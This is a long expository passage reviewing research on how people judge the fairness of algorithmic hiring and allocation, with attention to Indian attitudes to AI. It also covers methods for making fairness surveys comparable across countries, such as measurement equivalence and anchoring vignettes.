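The researchers had made up the programs and the accuracy figures. They actually hired people at random, and explained this to everyone afterwards.

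Each of 114 participants compared two of the programs and recommended one. They strongly preferred the more accurate program. They also tended to call the most accurate one the fairest, even though its extra accuracy came from information about parents.

Another 1,404 people applied for the job. Those who got it hardly cared which program had chosen them. Among those who didn't get it and had seen the accuracy figures, people judged by a program that used more than the test score were more satisfied and thought the decision better justified. Their ratings of its fairness did not differ significantly.

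Workers also received a $1 bonus, which they could share with the person who had supposedly recommended the program. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, rejected workers were less likely to share the bonus if the program had used their parents' occupation and income. Some people may therefore resent an apparently irrelevant question about their family without saying so in a survey.

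In a pilot survey of 50 people, ratings of how fair it was to use a piece of information closely followed its relevance to the job and had no relation to whether people could control it. This differs from the meritocratic view, which rejects inequality that comes from luck. Good eyesight is largely luck, but respondents seem to have regarded it as part of being able to do the job.

Workers with poor eyesight rated the fairness of the procedure, the decision and their overall experience about one point lower on a five-point scale than other workers did. Workers whose parents had low incomes differed little from the rest. Estornell and colleagues left out race and gender to avoid legal complications, and the job paid only 50 cents. People might therefore object more strongly if caste or gender were used to choose someone for a permanent post.

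### Favouring a disadvantaged group

An *affirmative algorithm* deliberately favours members of groups that have suffered discrimination. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 US residents about software that recommends whom to interview for a job or whom to release on bail. Some read that the software favoured historically marginalised people over others with similar qualifications or criminal records. Others read that it favoured historically privileged people or that it treated everyone alike, and the rest read nothing about groups.

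In both settings, participants rated equal treatment as fairer than favouring either kind of group. In hiring, they considered the affirmative algorithm fairer than the one that favoured the privileged, but in bail decisions they rated the two as about equally unfair.

Political views also mattered for hiring, and race for bail. More liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm more, but ratings of its fairness showed no clear trend with political views. Participants who weren't White considered the affirmative bail algorithm fairer than White participants did, but Lima and colleagues found no such difference for hiring.

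People may disagree partly because they have different ideas about who is marginalised. When asked which groups were marginalised, liberals were more likely than conservatives to name racial minorities, women or poor people. The disagreement would then reflect beliefs as well as fairness preferences. However, some participants first read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination, and this did not change their ratings. The paragraphs named no groups, so readers who thought nobody was marginalised, or who had other groups in mind, had little reason to change their view. Researchers could test this explanation by naming the groups, as India's reservation law does.

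The wording of such a question could matter as much as the rule. In the 20-job example, demographic parity gives 12 jobs to Group A and 8 to Group B, which makes a qualified applicant from Group B twice as likely to be hired as one from Group A. If Group B has suffered discrimination, this is what Lima and colleagues call an affirmative algorithm. The same person might accept this division when it is described as an "equal ratio" but reject it when it is described as favouritism towards a group.

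### A person or a program

Researchers have also asked whether people want software to make these decisions at all. Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied this in *Ruled by Robots* with 212 participants, nearly all students, from the University of Hamburg's pool of volunteers. Most earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. In pairs, they then chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute their combined tokens.

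The human option was an uninvolved participant whom the researchers had asked to make a fair decision. The algorithm drew on a survey in which 506 people in Britain and Germany had said how they would divide the same kinds of earnings. For example, when one worker had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, about 76 per cent of those surveyed left the tokens as they were, so the algorithm had a 76 per cent chance of doing the same.

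Participants chose the algorithm about 64 per cent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to choose it because it was impartial. To test this, they told some participants which of two paintings the human decision-maker and both members of the pair preferred, since a person might favour someone with the same taste. This information made no difference to how often participants chose the algorithm. But a shared taste in paintings is a weak substitute for caste or religion, and people who expect real discrimination might behave differently.

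A more likely reason is that participants were choosing between the views of several hundred people and those of one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that they were simply avoiding the risk of an odd individual decision, because participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choice. A better test would include a person who follows the survey results. If participants chose that person as often as the algorithm, the survey-based rule would explain the algorithm's popularity.

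Participants nevertheless rated human decisions as slightly fairer, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, even after the researchers controlled for the final distribution of tokens. Decisions that followed no consistent principle lowered the rating much more, by about 1.4 points, whether a human or the algorithm made them. The algorithm made such decisions 13 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for humans. It drew its decision separately for each kind of token, so it might let one worker keep everything earned by effort but split the earnings from talent equally.

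American job seekers were much less willing to leave a decision to software. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 of them pairs of hiring systems and asked which they would rather be judged by. The researchers randomly varied six characteristics of the systems, much as in a factorial survey. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

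| Change to the hiring system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review the decision | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
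| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The two studies differ too much to show that Germans trust algorithms more than Americans do. The Hamburg students were dividing a few euros, and their algorithm copied other people's ideas of fairness. The job seekers were thinking about their careers, and every system they saw wrongly rejected at least 10 per cent of qualified applicants.

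Respondents valued human review about as much when the software's error rate was 30 per cent as when it was 10 per cent, with any change probably smaller than 3 percentage points. If they had wanted review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that people value the right to a review partly for its own sake. Other explanations are possible, because they never told respondents how often a review would succeed.

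The bias audit had the smallest effect, although it is the feature most closely related to fairness metrics because it checks for differences between groups. Job seekers may care more about their own application than about group averages. They may also have reasoned that the system could fail the audit.

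## Indian attitudes to decisions made by algorithms

Pollsters often find Indians excited about artificial intelligence (AI) and willing to trust it. In one poll, 80 per cent of affluent Indians said they trusted AI systems not to discriminate or show bias. Their answers show how they believe AI behaves, but not how they think software should divide jobs or pay. Few researchers have asked Indians about that.

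### Excitement and trust

The 80 per cent figure comes from Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026), a press release on a 32-country online survey. About 1,000 Indians took part in March and April 2026. According to a separate Ipsos report on India (2026), they all belonged to the top band of a classification that Indian market researchers use to sort households by affluence. The head of Ipsos India also cautioned that the views came from a higher social class and were mainly urban.

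*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) draws on a very different sample. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in early 2025, and in India it interviewed a nationally representative group of adults face to face.

| Topic | Affluent Indians, online, 2026 | Indian adults, face to face, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 82% say they understand what AI is | 14% have heard or read a lot about AI, and 32% a little |
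| Feelings | 79% say AI makes them excited, and 63% say it makes them nervous | 16% are more excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life, 19% are more concerned than excited, and 39% are equally both |
| Trust | 80% trust AI systems not to discriminate or show bias, and 74% trust companies that use AI to protect their data | 89% trust India to regulate AI effectively |

Wealth and internet access probably explain much of the gap between the two polls, but the wording matters too. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so people could say yes to both, and at least 42 per cent did (79 + 63 − 100). Pew asked people to weigh one feeling against the other. Someone who was both excited and nervous would count as excited in the Ipsos poll but might well answer "equally" in the Pew poll.

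In the Pew survey, only South Korea had a smaller share of people who were mainly concerned than India. The share of Indians who were mainly excited, 16 per cent, matched the median for the 25 countries. But about 26 per cent of Indians gave no answer. Among those who did answer, 22 per cent were mainly excited and 26 per cent mainly concerned.

Although 89 per cent of Indian adults surveyed trust India to regulate AI, only 46 per cent said they had heard even a little about it. At least 43 per cent therefore expressed this trust without reporting that they had heard of AI. They were probably expressing confidence in their government or country rather than a view about AI.

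The two Ipsos documents describe one result differently. According to the India report, 63 per cent of respondents "fully trust AI to deliver without needing to verify the output". According to the press release, 63 per cent admit that they do not always check what AI produces. The press release is more believable, because people can skip a check when they are in a hurry, and it also reports that 67 per cent use AI tools even when they don't fully trust them.

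The question about discrimination comes closest to fairness, but people can mean opposite things by "discrimination". In the earlier example of Aditi and Kiran, who competed for a clerical post, a supporter of reservation might say that software discriminates if it ranks candidates by exam score alone, while an opponent might say that it discriminates if it applies a quota. Both could trust AI not to discriminate because each expects it to follow the rule they prefer.

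### Accepting a decision

Researchers who interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed another 459 found that 79.2 per cent of survey respondents accepted decisions made by AI. They called this "AI authority", meaning that people let AI influence their actions without adequate evidence of its capabilities. Users had faith in the systems, forgave their failures, blamed themselves when something went wrong and felt grateful for the service.

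People can accept a decision for reasons unrelated to fairness. Suppose a lending app turns down Nisha, who runs a tea stall. She may think the decision was correct, assume she filled in the form badly, or think the decision was unfair but see no point in disputing it. If a researcher asks only whether she accepts the decision, she could say yes in all three cases.

There is some evidence that Indians put up with algorithms because they have no alternative. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier interviews with 29 users of instant-loan apps in India who were short of money. They had few other places to borrow, so they often accepted intrusive data collection and unexplained decisions. Similarly, some of the farm labourers in Odisha privately took a wage that most labourers considered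 unacceptable.

People outside India also defer to AI. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports interviews with chatbot users in India and the United States. They largely assumed that a chatbot's answers accurately reflected the sources it linked to, because they imagined that it had read and understood them as a person would. This is only a partial test of deference to AI, because trusting a chatbot's summary is a smaller matter than letting software decide on a loan.

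### Students judge six uses of AI

A later experiment found much less deference among Indian law students. The researchers recruited 192 students by email, 108 from a leading technology institute and 84 from a leading law institute. Each student read six vignettes in English about possible uses of AI in India and rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support):

- facial recognition to prevent thefts at cash machines
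- software that detects skin cancer
- a language model that assists judges
- facial recognition to catch people who travel on the metro without a ticket
- software that filters hate speech for internet providers
- a tool that assesses risk in bail decisions

Half of the students, chosen at random, read that a public body had developed or was running the system, and the rest read that a private company was responsible. Students supported the public version more in every case except the hate-speech filter. Those who explained their ratings worried that companies would profit from personal data or charge patients high prices.

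On average, technology students were neutral or favourable towards every use except the two in court. Law students were unfavourable towards every use except cancer detection. Their comments often cited the right to privacy and the dangers of state surveillance.

The researchers assigned the public and private versions at random, so they can be fairly confident that ownership affected these students' support. The experiment can't establish how many Indians support AI in courts or hospitals, because the students attended two of the country's most selective institutions, volunteered to take part and were mostly urban and well off. The sample of law students was also small. When analysed separately, the law students showed a statistically significant preference for public ownership in only one of the six cases.

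Hindu students were more supportive of facial recognition on the metro than students from religious minorities. Students from historically disadvantaged castes were more supportive of the hate-speech filter. Both results make sense, since a few minority students wrote about being treated as criminals, and several students from disadvantaged castes wrote about the need to curb hate speech. But the researchers looked at religion, caste, age, gender and location in six cases. If that amounts to 30 tests, one or two would look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. A larger sample could show whether these differences are real.

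The students rated their support for the tools rather than their fairness. Someone could think a bail tool is fair and still oppose it because they believe a judge should give reasons. The students were not asked in any of the vignettes how to share out jobs or pay.

### Do the usual fairness tests suit India?

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, argue that researchers designed the standard methods for testing algorithms around Western, especially American, conditions. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice for at least ten years. They also examined policies, news reports and AI systems already in use. Their argument covers several assumptions, with stronger evidence for some than for others.

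**The data may not cover everyone.** About half of Indians had no internet access when Sambasivan and colleagues wrote, and women, villagers and Adivasis (members of India's indigenous tribes) made up most of them. More Indians are online now, but unequal access can still distort what software learns. Many of the experts cited apps that map dangerous places from users' reports. Middle-class users tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe, which could bring heavier policing to those areas.

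Records in India do not always describe the person they name. Women often borrow a phone from someone else in the household, and when officials survey door to door, the head of the household, usually a man, may answer on a woman's behalf. One researcher found women taking out and repaying loans in the names of male relatives because they expected credit scoring to be biased against women. A lender that compared repayment by men and women would then attribute these women's repayments to the men. Equal opportunity, the metric that compares qualified people in each group, would be measured incorrectly because the lender had misidentified who was creditworthy.

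Research on algorithmic fairness assumes that researchers know which groups to compare and can identify them. Most of it looks at race and gender. Sambasivan and colleagues list seven dimensions of disadvantage in India: caste, gender, religion, disability, class, ethnicity, and gender identity and sexual orientation. Software can pick these up indirectly. A surname may reveal caste or religion, and spending on beef or pork may reveal religion. But these clues are unreliable. A postcode is a poor guide to wealth because slums and expensive houses often share one. A motorbike marks a family as rich in a village, but one computer scientist called it "a nuisance" in Mumbai.

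A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose 100 upper-caste and 100 Dalit candidates apply for jobs, and the software selects 30 of the upper-caste candidates and 10 of the Dalits. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's caste guesses it from surnames and gets 20 people in each group wrong. If the software selects the misclassified people at the same rates as the rest of their true group, the auditor will find:

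| Group, according to the auditor | Who is really in it | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Upper caste | 80 upper-caste candidates and 20 Dalits | 24 + 2 = 26 |
| Dalit | 80 Dalits and 20 upper-caste candidates | 8 + 6 = 14 |

The true gap is 20 percentage points, but the auditor measures only 12. Asking candidates for their caste would solve this, though some might fear the employer would use the answer against them.

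Sambasivan and colleagues trace popular fairness metrics such as equal opportunity and equalized odds to American law, but nearly all of their interviewees brought up reservation, India's quota system, as a way to make algorithms fair. A quota, unlike demographic parity, doesn't depend on who applies. If 100 people apply for 20 posts, a 15 per cent quota for Scheduled Castes guarantees these candidates 3 posts. Demographic parity would give them 8 posts if 40 of the applicants were from Scheduled Castes, and 1 if only 5 were.

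Quotas also make the software's task harder. Indian colleges often admit students through a joint system that covers hundreds of courses and has to combine test scores, each student's ranked choices and several quotas. Economists have studied how to match people to places under such limits, but Sambasivan and colleagues found that researchers on algorithmic fairness had paid the problem little attention.

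Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described obstacles to noticing and correcting unfair algorithms in India. In the United States, researchers tested facial recognition software, journalists publicised its failures, and some cities and companies stopped using or selling it. The interviewees said that outsiders in India often couldn't obtain the data or even the results they would need for such a test. A journalist among them said the Indian technology press mostly covered business and asked few hard questions. Software has also replaced some of the local officials who used to sort out problems. One interviewee explained that when a central computer stops a family's welfare payments, people don't know what went wrong or whom to ask.

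These claims are mostly about India's data and institutions, on which experienced activists and lawyers are good sources. Still, Sambasivan and colleagues chose experts who were likely to have seen algorithms do harm, and interviewed them in English. A third of the experts were outside India. Sambasivan and colleagues also say that the same concerns may apply in other countries. The metrics work as well for caste as for race once the data are right, so the case against using them at all is weaker than the case against relying on them alone.

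The interviews were with experts, so they don't show what the Indian public considers fair. Nearly all of the experts mentioned reservation, but that doesn't mean most Indians would want an employer's software to apply quotas. Sambasivan and colleagues cite some research on fairness preferences, including a study of children in seven countries. Children in all seven, including India, came to dislike receiving less than another child, while children in the West were more likely than the others to dislike receiving more. But the study involved no algorithms, and children's reactions are a poor guide to what adults think about hiring.

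### Drivers and couriers

Millions of Indians depend on software for their work or are supervised by it. Sambasivan and colleagues describe cities that made Dalit sanitation workers wear trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS. Some women avoided using the toilet while wearing one, in case the camera recorded them.

App-based driving and delivery come closer to algorithmic allocation, because the software also shares out jobs and pay. Typically, a company's app offers each trip or order to a worker nearby and calculates the pay from distance and time. The company may add a bonus for reaching a target, and may suspend workers whose ratings fall too low. Unions in India have complained that companies cut rates without warning, block accounts without a hearing and don't explain how the app assigns jobs.

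Suppose an app pays ₹300 extra to any courier who delivers ten orders after 9 p.m. Farida is as fast as Joseph but goes home at eight because the streets near her don't feel safe at night. The company applies the same rule to both, and Joseph has done more work at an unpopular hour. But Sambasivan and colleagues note that Indian women tend to travel shorter distances for reasons of safety and cost, so women as a group would probably earn less from the bonus. Whether that is fair depends on whether one sees Farida's hours as a choice or as bad luck. A survey could put this case to the Indian public and to couriers.

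Records from the apps wouldn't fully show how work is shared out. One of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees said that auto-rickshaw drivers sometimes cancel a ride in the app and then carry the passenger for cash. The company would record a cancellation and no earnings. If its software offers fewer trips to drivers who cancel, it may penalise a driver who needed cash that day. Anyone using these records to compare drivers' incomes by caste or religion would also miss the cash.

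State laws have begun to deal with some of the unions' complaints. Rajasthan passed India's first law on platform work in 2023. It requires workers to be registered, sets up a board to hear grievances and run welfare schemes, and imposes a fee on transactions to fund the schemes. Karnataka's 2025 law also requires companies to tell workers how to get information about automated systems that affect their earnings and working conditions, and to take steps to prevent these systems from discriminating by caste, religion, gender and certain other characteristics. Before dismissing a worker, companies must normally give written reasons and 14 days' notice.

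Neither law sets rules for how an app should divide orders between couriers. Karnataka's ban on discrimination also doesn't specify which fairness metric, if any, a company must meet. A company that doesn't record its couriers' caste would struggle to check for caste discrimination, and guessing caste from surnames could hide much of the gap, as it did for the auditor.

The nearest survey in the region is from Bangladesh, and it covers fairness. Rasel and colleagues, at a university in Dhaka, wrote a questionnaire in Bangla and English with five scenarios, including one about ride-sharing, in which respondents judge possible bias and say what explanations or control they would expect. They planned to survey 450 to 500 people, many of them students and at least a quarter from rural areas, and were still collecting answers in August 2025. They mention early signs that judgments depend on the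 harm people see, on who they are and on how open the company is, but they give no figures to compare with India's. They also treat respondents mainly as users of digital services, and a passenger who thinks a fare is fair may not know what the driver is paid.

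## When the same question measures the same thing in two countries

The economist Amartya Sen noted in 2002 that people in Kerala lived longer than people in any other Indian state but reported the most illness. People in Bihar, who had far worse medical care, were among those who reported the least. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes Sen's example to show how differently people can understand the same question. Keralites may expect better health and know more about disease. People could also understand questions about fair pay differently, so a gap between Indian and Norwegian answers isn't enough to show that Indians and Norwegians have different fairness preferences.

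### Three sources of bias

*Cross Cultural Research Methods in Psychology* (2015) distinguishes bias in the concept, in the method and in a single question.

A concept differs between two countries when people there include different things in it. Suppose a survey measures support for merit by asking about exam results and sales figures. If people in one country also count training younger colleagues as merit, the survey covers only part of what they mean. Researchers can disagree about concepts too. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 23 of them from the United States. Some computer scientists used "procedural fairness" to mean only which personal information an algorithm takes into account. Social scientists usually included whether the algorithm is consistent and whether people can get a decision reversed.

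Bias in the method comes from the sample, the interview or the answer scale. A Norwegian might sit alone at a computer to answer questions about pay, while a farm labourer in Odisha answers aloud with a landowner's relative listening. The labourer may be reluctant to call low wages unfair, even if he thinks they are.

People also have different *response styles*, or habits in using a scale. Some tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence), and some tend to choose the ends of the scale (extreme responding). Researchers can reduce the effect of acquiescence by including opposite statements. Suppose Gopal agrees with everything. On a scale from 1 to 5, he gives a 5 to both "large pay gaps are fair" and "large pay gaps are unfair". The researcher reverses the second answer to 1, so Gopal's average is 3, the middle of the scale. With only the first statement, he would have looked like a strong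 supporter of large pay gaps.

One question in an otherwise sound survey can measure different things in two countries. If a survey asks whether better workers should get a larger bonus, an American may think of a reward for performance, while an Indian may think of the bonus that many employers give at Diwali, a Hindu festival, and see no reason to vary it.

### From an attitude to an answer

Researchers often describe how an attitude becomes an answer with an equation:

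*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*

- *x* is the person's answer, such as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.
- *η* (eta) is the attitude, which nobody can observe directly.
- *λ* (lambda) is how much the answer rises when the attitude strengthens by one unit.
- *τ* (tau) is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero.
- *ε* (epsilon) is random error, such as a moment of inattention.

Two countries' answers are fully comparable if *λ* and *τ* are the same in both. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) compares the problem to measuring roads in miles and kilometres. The formula for converting miles into kilometres is known, but survey researchers have to estimate theirs from the answers.

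Equivalence comes in three levels, each of which includes the one above it in the table.

| Level | What must be the same in both countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Whether people distinguish the same attitudes, such as support for merit and support for need |
| Metric | *λ* for each question | Differences within each country, such as the gap between rich and poor respondents |
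| Scalar | *τ* for each question | The countries' averages |

Temperature scales illustrate the metric level. A rise of ten degrees is the same change in Celsius and Kelvin, but a reading of 300 is a different temperature on each scale.

To test for equivalence, researchers need several questions about the same attitude. They fit the equation to both countries' answers, first letting *λ* and *τ* differ between the countries and then requiring each to be the same in both. If the second version fits much worse, they reject equivalence. A poll with only one question about fairness can't be tested this way.

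Even two questions can reveal a possible problem. The 2019 ISSP survey asked people whether income differences in their country were too large and how fair the distribution of income was. *Fairness Perceptions Trump Perceptions of Disparities* (Zmerli, 2022), a conference presentation, compared the answers of more than 44,000 people in 29 countries. The two answers tended to be less closely related in more unequal countries, which could mean that *λ* differs between countries for at least one of the questions. But people may also have good reasons to answer the questions differently. About 13 per cent of respondents called the distribution fair and the differences too large, and someone who accepts how incomes arise could still want smaller gaps. In Japan, nearly 30 per cent didn't answer the fairness question, so the Japanese average leaves out many people who may have found it hard to judge.

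Some psychologists think researchers demand equivalence too often. Tests for equivalence grew out of concern about unfair selection of individuals, but researchers comparing countries may be interested in the differences that these tests treat as errors. If "merit" means something different in India, that is worth knowing, but it doesn't allow a researcher to say that Indians value merit less.

### When averages differ but attitudes don't

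Suppose people in two countries, A and B, read that one worker earns twice as much as another because she produces twice as much. They rate the fairness of the gap from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Attitudes in the two countries are identical, but people in country B use the top of the scale more freely, so they answer one point higher.

| Attitude | Share of people in each country | Answer in country A | Answer in country B |
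|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 20% | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 40% | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 20% | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 10% | 6 | 7 |
| **Average: 4** | | **4** | **5** |

In the equation, *λ* is 1 in both countries, while *τ* is 0 in A and 1 in B. A researcher who compared the averages would conclude that people in B accept more inequality.

Adding more questions might not reveal the mistake. If people in B answer every question one point higher and *λ* is the same for every question, their answers look exactly like those of people with stronger attitudes. The scalar test detects a shift only when it affects some questions more than others, so a survey can pass the test and still give misleading averages.

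A randomised change can avoid this problem. Suppose the researcher tells a random half of the people in each country that the gap came from a lottery, and this lowers the attitude of everyone told by one unit. Their average falls from 4 to 3 in A and from 5 to 4 in B, so the researcher correctly finds the same effect in both countries.

In symbols, let *η*₀ be the average attitude in the original version and *η*₁ the average in the lottery version. The effect on the answers is:

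(*τ* + *λη*₁) − (*τ* + *λη*₀) = *λ*(*η*₁ − *η*₀)

Because *τ* cancels out, the effects are comparable if *λ* is the same in both countries, even when the averages are not comparable. The change must also mean the same thing in both countries and must not alter how people use the scale.

People also need room on the scale to change their answers. If the change had raised attitudes by one unit instead, the 10 per cent of people in B who already answered 7 could not have given a higher answer. The average would have risen by 1 in A but by only 0.9 in B.

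Extreme responding causes a different error. Suppose people in country C have the same attitudes but stretch their answers away from the middle, so that *λ* is 1.5 and *τ* is −2. Their average is −2 + 1.5 × 4 = 4, the same as in A. But the lottery lowers it to 2.5, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that people in C care more about luck. The researcher can reduce this error by also testing the effect of one worker having a sick child. Dividing the lottery's effect by the sick child's effect within each country removes *λ* and indicates how much luck matters relative to need, provided neither change pushes many people to the ends of the scale.

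### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues developed a way to compare averages too. *Anchoring vignettes* are descriptions of hypothetical people that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. The method has four steps:

1. Ask respondents to rate themselves.
2. Describe several people who have more or less of the quality in question.
3. Ask respondents to rate each of these people on the same scale.
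4. Work out where each respondent's own rating falls among the others.

King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents then rated five people who lacked clean drinking water. One of them, Alison, supported a candidate who had promised to fix the problem and was about to win. Another, Moses, could not vote and was suffering in silence.

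Before the correction, the Chinese respondents seemed to have more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. The correction reversed the order. About 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's.

A similar method might work for fairness preferences. Suppose respondents rate how much inequality they accept, from 1 to 7. On the same scale, they also rate Rekha, who thinks a manager should earn at most twice as much as a cleaner, and Vikram, who thinks ten times as much is fine. A simple version of the correction is (*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁), where *y* is the respondent's own rating and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the ratings for Rekha and Vikram.

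| Respondent | Own rating | Rekha | Vikram | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5 | 3 | 7 | (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.5 |
| Lars | 4 | 2 | 6 | (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5 |

Asha's rating is higher, but both place themselves halfway between Rekha and Vikram.

The correction depends on two assumptions. One is *response consistency*, which means that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the people in the vignettes. It would fail if Asha gave herself a low rating to look generous but judged Vikram strictly.

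*Vignette equivalence* means that all respondents understand the people in the vignettes the same way, apart from random error. In the political example, it would fail if some respondents thought of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections. In the fairness example, one respondent may think Vikram respects managers' skills, while another, who associates cleaning with Dalits, may think he looks down on cleaners.

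Researchers should also avoid asking how fair the pay in a vignette is. People who disagree about fairness will rate the same pay differently, and the correction would treat their real disagreement as a difference in how they use the scale. Vignettes that describe what Rekha and Vikram believe avoid this problem, because respondents can agree on what someone believes without sharing the belief.

*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia, including Vadu, a rural area of India. Respondents rated their own mobility, memory and learning, as well as those of people described in vignettes. Vignette equivalence did not hold between countries, although a less strict visual check suggested only small differences for mobility.

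Within the Indian sample, vignette equivalence held between men and women and across ages and levels of education. But 91 per cent of the participants in Vadu had at most a primary education, so the test is weak evidence of how Indian graduates would read the vignettes.

To test response consistency, Hirve and colleagues compared people's ratings with measured abilities, such as the time they took to walk four metres. The assumption failed the strict test in India, though it might pass a looser one for moving around and learning. Only 40 Indians took the mobility test and 112 took the memory and learning test. Views of fairness can't be checked against a physical measure like walking speed, but researchers could compare people's ratings with how they divide real money between two workers.

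Vignettes also make surveys longer and more tiring. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposes using pictures instead of text. Pictures might help respondents who read little, but a belief about fair pay is harder to draw than a person who has trouble walking.

### Choices without a rating scale

A spectator who divides $6 between two workers doesn't use a rating scale, so a habit of agreeing or choosing high numbers can't distort the answer. Such an experiment is equivalent across countries if people with the same view of fairness would make the same choice in each. Defaults, instructions and stakes can prevent this.

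The default division of $6 and $0 can distort results much as *τ* and *λ* do. Spectators who are reluctant to change any division raise their country's average score and shrink the measured effect of merit. Random assignment therefore solves the problem only if this reluctance is equally common in both countries.

Instructions can also mean different things in different countries. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the Global Preference Survey, which measured patience, willingness to take risks, generosity and related traits among 80,000 people in 76 countries. According to its *Online Appendix*, the word "lottery" troubled some Muslim participants in a trial of the questions, so the researchers changed it to "draw". The $6 experiment depends on a lottery, so a spectator who disapproves of gambling might judge the gambling rather than the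 luck.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same stakes. In the 60-country experiment, Almås and colleagues adjusted the $6 for local prices. Falk and colleagues instead set the amounts in their questions at the same share of each country's median income. If real incomes are ten times as high in one country as in another, a sum that buys the same meal in both is ten times as large a share of income in the poorer one. Spectators there might take the decision more seriously or find the winner's gain harder to ignore. Varying the sum at random within each country would show whether its size affects their decisions.

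### Personality questions in poorer countries

Established questionnaires can work much less well outside the countries where researchers developed them. Questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness, are a well-known example. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. Most of the surveys used the same 15 questions, three for each trait. The paper compared the answers with those of Americans and of volunteers who had taken a personality test on a website.

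| Sample | Average correlation between questions about the same trait | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys in poorer countries | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Website volunteers in poorer countries | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Americans | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Reliability here means how consistently the three questions measure the same thing. If *r* is their average correlation, reliability is roughly 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*). Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. A true correlation of 0.50 between a trait and income would appear as about 0.33 in the poorer countries' surveys and 0.42 in the American data, even if income were measured without error.

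The surveys also had a configural problem. When Laajaj and colleagues grouped the questions by how people answered them, all 15 fell under the intended traits in only 2 of 23 survey datasets. In the website data, they did so in 10 of 14 countries. The website volunteers came from countries that the surveys also covered, so culture is unlikely to be the main cause.

Education does not seem to explain the difference. Although 81 per cent of the volunteers had been to college, compared with 25 per cent of people in one large group of the surveys, the results were no better when the researchers looked only at survey respondents with a college education. The volunteers may have paid more attention, because they had chosen to take the test and wanted to see their results.

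Answers depended partly on the interviewer. In two surveys that assigned interviewers at random, differences between interviewers accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in answers in Kenya and 3 per cent in Colombia. In a separate trial with 330 Colombian farmers, those who answered on paper were slightly more consistent than those who spoke to an interviewer, but the differences could have been due to chance.

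Fairness questions might work better than these, since many concern a concrete case rather than a person's general character. But when Indians are interviewed face to face and Americans by telephone, as in the Global Preference Survey, an interviewer's effect on the answers could still look like a difference between countries.

### Choosing questions that predict behaviour

Falk and colleagues tested their questions against behaviour before using them worldwide. They asked 409 German students to make choices with real money and to answer many survey questions. For the worldwide survey, they kept the 12 questions that best predicted the choices. For most traits, they combined a specific hypothetical choice with a self-rating. To measure generosity, for example, they asked people how much of an unexpected €1,000, or its local equivalent, they would donate, and how willing they were to give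 to good causes.

The hypothetical choices are better for comparing countries because everyone considers the same situation. When asked "How willing are you to give?", people have to decide what counts as willing. The survey's question about punishing unfair treatment of others is vaguer because respondents also have to decide what is unfair. Two people could be equally willing to punish but disagree about whether paying a needy worker more is unfair to a better worker.

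Survey questions with similar labels may measure different things. Falk and colleagues compared their generosity measure with a World Values Survey question about how important it is to do something for the good of society. Across 35 countries, the correlation was 0.20, which could easily be due to chance. A country could rank high on one measure and low on the other.

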